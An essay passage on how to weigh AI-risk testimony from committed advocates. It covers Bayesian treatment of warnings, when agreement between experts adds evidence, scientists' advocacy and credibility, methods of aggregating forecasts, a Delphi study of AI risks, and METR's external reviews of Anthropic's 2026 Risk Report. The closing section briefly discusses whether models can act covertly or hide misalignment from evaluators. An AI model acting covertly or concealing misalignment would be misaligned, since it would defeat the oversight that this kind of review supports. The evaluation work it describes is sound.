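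A more reserved expert would warn with probability 0.40 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it were not. Across 100 dangerous cases and 1,900 safe ones, this expert would give 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones. About 30 percent of the warnings are correct, so hearing one should raise the estimate from 5 percent to about 30 percent. The reserved expert misses most of the real dangers, but each warning is much stronger evidence than one from the committed advocate.

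The listener's new odds are the starting odds multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities. The starting odds are 1 to 19, or 5 percent. For the reserved expert, the ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.05, or 8, which gives odds of 8 to 19, or about 30 percent. For the campaigner, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which hardly changes the odds.

The same calculation works for someone who wants AI to advance faster. Suppose this person would reassure us with probability 0.95 if AI were safe and 0.90 if it were dangerous, and would otherwise warn us of danger.

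| Speaker | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigner for caution | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Reserved expert | 30% | 3.2% |
| Campaigner for acceleration | 9.5% | 4.7% |

A listener learns much more from a surprising statement by either campaigner than from a predictable one, which should barely change their estimate of the risk. If the campaigner for caution examines a system and doesn't warn about it, the listener should roughly halve that estimate. If the campaigner for acceleration warns about it, the listener should nearly double it.

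In practice nobody knows these probabilities, so a listener could pick values that justify dismissing anyone they dislike. If the campaigner for caution warned in only 50 percent of safe cases instead of 90, a warning would raise the estimate to 9 percent instead of 5.3. A speaker's past behaviour offers some guidance. Someone who has lowered their estimate after good news, called some feared systems harmless, or said in advance what would change their mind is more likely to be responding to evidence.

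### When does agreement add evidence?

Suppose a second reserved expert, just as reliable as the first, studies the same danger separately and also warns of it. If their errors are unrelated, both would warn in 16 of the 100 dangerous cases and in about five of the 1,900 safe ones. The listener's estimate should then rise from 30 to 77 percent.

If the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, the estimate should stay at 30 percent. Goldman compares this to a guru's devoted followers, whose agreement adds no evidence no matter how many of them there are. This holds even though the followers are right as often as the guru.

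Goldman shows that the same can be true of people who don't always follow the leader. Suppose the second expert endorses 80 percent of the first expert's warnings, whether or not they are correct. Both then warn in 32 of the dangerous cases and 76 of the safe ones, so about 30 percent of their shared warnings (32 out of 108) are still correct. Agreement adds evidence only if the second expert is more likely to endorse a correct warning than a mistaken one.

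This doesn't require the two experts to work in isolation. A researcher might read a colleague's case for concern, look for objections the colleague had missed, and agree only after answering them. Goldman would count this agreement as partly independent, because the researcher might have caught a mistake. Someone who joins a campaign because their friends have joined hasn't checked the argument in this way.

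A large group can deserve less weight than a small one if its members are less reliable or their opinions depend more on each other's. Goldman says he would not trust creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists. For the same reason, a statement about AI with 1,000 signatures provides less evidence than 1,000 independent judgments would. Counting each person's view separately would exaggerate the evidence from AI safety researchers who read the same few books, and equally from advocates of acceleration who share employers and investors.

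### Should experts campaign?

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke describes several roles a scientist can take in public debate. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice to one preferred policy. An honest broker sets out a range of policies, explains what each might achieve, and leaves the decision to others. On AI, an issue advocate might argue for a worldwide pause, while an honest broker might compare a pause with licensing, outside audits and no new rules, under both low and high estimates of the risk.

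Pielke thinks scientists can be advocates. He mainly objects to those who advocate by stealth, presenting a political preference as if the science required it. This mistake is easy to make about extinction from AI, because "the risk is 10 percent" can sound as though it settles what to do. Someone could accept that figure and still oppose a pause in AI development, for example because they think less careful developers would get ahead.

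The opposing view is that an expert who discovers a grave danger has a duty to campaign, just as a doctor who found poison in the water supply should press the town to act. On this view, evidence can lead experts to become advocates, so discounting all advocates would mean discounting the people who took the evidence most seriously.

Scientists who campaigned on their predictions have been both right and wrong. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Rowland campaigned for a ban for years against opposition from industry, and he was right. Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who campaigned to limit population growth, predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve during the 1970s, but nothing on that scale happened. Rowland and Ehrlich were both sincere and well qualified, so knowing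 that they campaigned would not have helped anyone tell which of them was right.

The opposing view is right about the moment when an expert changes their mind. Suppose the reserved expert in the earlier example gives a first warning, which moves the listener to 30 percent, and then becomes a full-time campaigner who would warn in almost any circumstances. At a ratio of 1.06, the next warning raises the estimate by only about one percentage point. But the first warning is still as informative as it was, so a listener should discount the later warnings and keep the weight they gave to the original change of mind.

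Deciding how much weight to give a committed advocate's estimate requires knowing what the person believed before becoming an advocate and why they changed their mind. A machine-learning researcher who had dismissed the danger for years and then became alarmed offers better evidence than someone who entered the field already worried. People can reinterpret their own past, so what they wrote at the time is a better guide than what they remember.

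### How does advocacy affect scientists' credibility?

In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025) tested how Americans judge scientists who express political views. They first analysed Twitter posts by 97,737 American academics from 2016 to 2022. About 44 percent of the academics had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate policy, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7 percent of other American users.

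A representative sample of 1,700 Americans viewed invented academic profiles, which included political posts based on real ones. Respondents rated politically neutral scientists as the most credible, and credibility fell further as the views expressed grew stronger.

| Scientist's apparent politics | Loss of credibility compared with a neutral scientist | Fall in willingness to read their opinions |
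|---|---|---|
| Strong Republican | 39% | 42% |
| Moderate Republican | 9% | 8% |
| Moderate Democrat | 7% | 4.5% |
| Strong Democrat | 11% | 10.7% |

The main results held in a second sample of 2,000 people, which brought the total to 3,700. Ratings depended heavily on the rater's party. Democrats rated Democratic and neutral scientists about equally but trusted Republican ones less, while Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican scientists. Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed 128 scientists, who expected a larger penalty than the experiment found. Many said they hesitated to share political views online.

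An earlier experiment, reported in 2017 by John Kotcher and colleagues, was more encouraging for advocates. According to Alabrese and colleagues, it found that advocacy by climate scientists hardly affected their credibility unless they supported nuclear power.

The two results are compatible, because urging action on a problem within one's own field is different from signalling support for a political party. Similarly, the scientists surveyed by Alabrese and colleagues found it more acceptable to express opinions within their expertise than outside it. However, this distinction is not always clear to the public. In a further test with invented economists, even sharing research on a politically charged topic reduced their credibility among some respondents.

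Neither experiment was about AI. If their results apply to it, a computer scientist who calls for safety tests might lose little credibility, while one who attacks President Trump's AI policy might lose a lot among Republicans. Calling for safety tests could also become more damaging to a scientist's credibility as the parties move apart on AI.

The experiments measured how much people trust scientists, not how much they should. A careful listener would discount a speaker who would say the same thing whatever the evidence. Many respondents instead discounted speakers from the other party, even though a speaker's party may have no bearing on the quality of their research. Advocates who avoid party politics may therefore persuade more people even if they are no more reliable.

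### Combining estimates from people with commitments

A government or research team can rely less on any single advocate by combining the views of many experts, but every method of combining views has weaknesses.

Disclosure of interests is the simplest safeguard. It works best for money, because people can list their employers, shares and grants. A friendship, a reputation or a belief that has shaped someone's life for a decade is harder to disclose. Readers also can't tell from a list of interests how much to discount an estimate, so they may ignore the list or dismiss the expert entirely.

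Organisers can draw a panel from different backgrounds so that no single community dominates, but they have to decide which backgrounds matter and how many people to invite from each. Suppose worried experts' estimates average 30 percent and sceptics' average 1 percent. A panel with ten of each would average 15.5 percent, while one with five worried experts and fifteen sceptics would average about 8 percent. Inviting equal numbers can give a poorly supported view too much weight, as it would if creationists held half the seats on a panel about evolution.

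The method of averaging matters too. Besides the mean and the median, a third method averages people's odds, usually by multiplying them together and, with five people, taking the fifth root. For panellists who put the risk at 0.1, 1, 5, 10 and 90 percent, this gives 5.3 percent, compared with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 21.2 percent.

Averaging odds in this way gives weight to the difference between 1 percent and 0.1 percent, which barely affects the mean. It also gives anyone with an extremely low estimate great influence. If the lowest panellist answered one in a million instead of 0.1 percent, the mean and median would hardly change, but the averaged odds would fall to 1.4 percent. An answer of exactly zero would make the result zero, which is a practical problem because some superforecasters in the 2022 tournament answered zero.

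The median is a good defence against a few committed advocates on either side because extreme answers barely move it. But if most of the panel are advocates, the middle answer will be an advocate's. The median also ignores how strongly the minority disagrees, even if that minority has the best evidence.

Weighting people's estimates by their track records avoids judging their motives. But it requires questions with known answers, and for AI these are mostly about technical progress and adoption. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on such questions was unrelated to estimates of long-term risk. Track records can also mislead when a warning succeeds. Governments agreed to phase out the gases Rowland had warned about, so the worst damage never happened. Someone who knew only the outcome might conclude that he had exaggerated.

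### A Delphi study of 272 specialists

The Delphi method collects estimates in several anonymous rounds. Between rounds, participants see how others answered and why, and can revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful person to dominate, and it lets people change their minds without embarrassment.

Saeri and colleagues used this method in their study of 24 kinds of AI risk. The 272 participants gave their first answers in September 2025. In October and November they saw charts of the group's answers and anonymous explanations, and 214 people completed all three rounds. Each participant divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so they could express uncertainty.

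If companies and governments did nothing new, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With practical and affordable safety measures, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12 percent, but all 24 risks stayed at 5 percent or above.

These numbers are far higher than most forecasts of catastrophe, partly because the threshold was a million deaths, compared with about 800 million in the 2022 tournament. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some ordinary problems already cause more than $10 billion of damage each year and would have counted as catastrophes.

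The 18 risks also can't simply be added together, because they overlap. For example, a cyberattack could result from both dangerous capabilities and competition between companies. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn that they didn't ask for this combined probability.

Three anonymous rounds of discussion can't correct for who joins the panel. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or through other participants' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. About 109 others came through a public form, where people could nominate themselves, or through outreach in professional networks. Participants also rated only the risks they felt qualified to judge, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Someone who has chosen to specialise in AI-enabled weapons may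 be unusually worried about them. Every stage of this process could favour people who are already worried.

The rounds also make the answers less independent. A participant's move towards the group adds evidence if a good argument prompted it, but not if they moved because the chart made their answer look odd. Comparing the first and last rounds would show how far people moved, but not why. Large disagreements about severity remained at the end, especially about how likely the worst outcomes were.

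Anonymity also conflicts with disclosure. Saeri and colleagues state that some panellists may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI, and that reporting only combined results limits the influence of those interests. Combined reporting does keep any one person from standing out, but readers then can't see whether, for example, people at AI companies gave lower estimates than people at campaign groups.

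The published report combines estimates with what Pielke calls issue advocacy. Many panellists are also listed as authors, and the report calls for "urgent, concrete action rather than further delay", including regulation and mandatory insurance. The advocacy doesn't discredit the estimates, since the panel gave them before the report appeared and the data are public. But the panel wasn't asked which measures would work, so the recommendations have less support than the estimates.

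### Outsiders checking an interested party

Another way to handle a committed source is to let outsiders examine its evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger from the company's own models. It argues that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

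Anthropic has an obvious interest in a low risk rating, because a high one could scare customers and regulators. In October, the testing organisation METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

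The distinction matters because the models' abilities are improving quickly. If the models are safe mainly because they can't do enough harm, the conclusion could no longer hold for the next generation. The rating also covers only existing models, so someone could accept it and still expect a catastrophe within ten years.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or stop its publication. It removed nothing, and its feedback led only to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions. But readers would probably never have seen a vetoed review, so the published reviews could look more favourable than the full set.

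METR had much more access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR was allowed to disclose this, but readers still can't see the main reasons for its conclusions, so they have to treat much of the assessment as testimony.

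This makes METR's independence important. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR accepts free use of companies' models, though not cash, and that $10 million of its recent funding came indirectly from a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands and can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR also lacks the legal powers of bank supervisors, to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators.

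These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to ignore its findings, because it has repeatedly criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. A reviewer that approved everything would give readers almost no information, however good its access. METR's ties could bias it in either direction, since it has friends at the companies but belongs to a research community that worries about losing control of AI. A second review by people with no ties to either group would help show whether those relationships affect METR's judgement, provided Anthropic let them see the same evidence.
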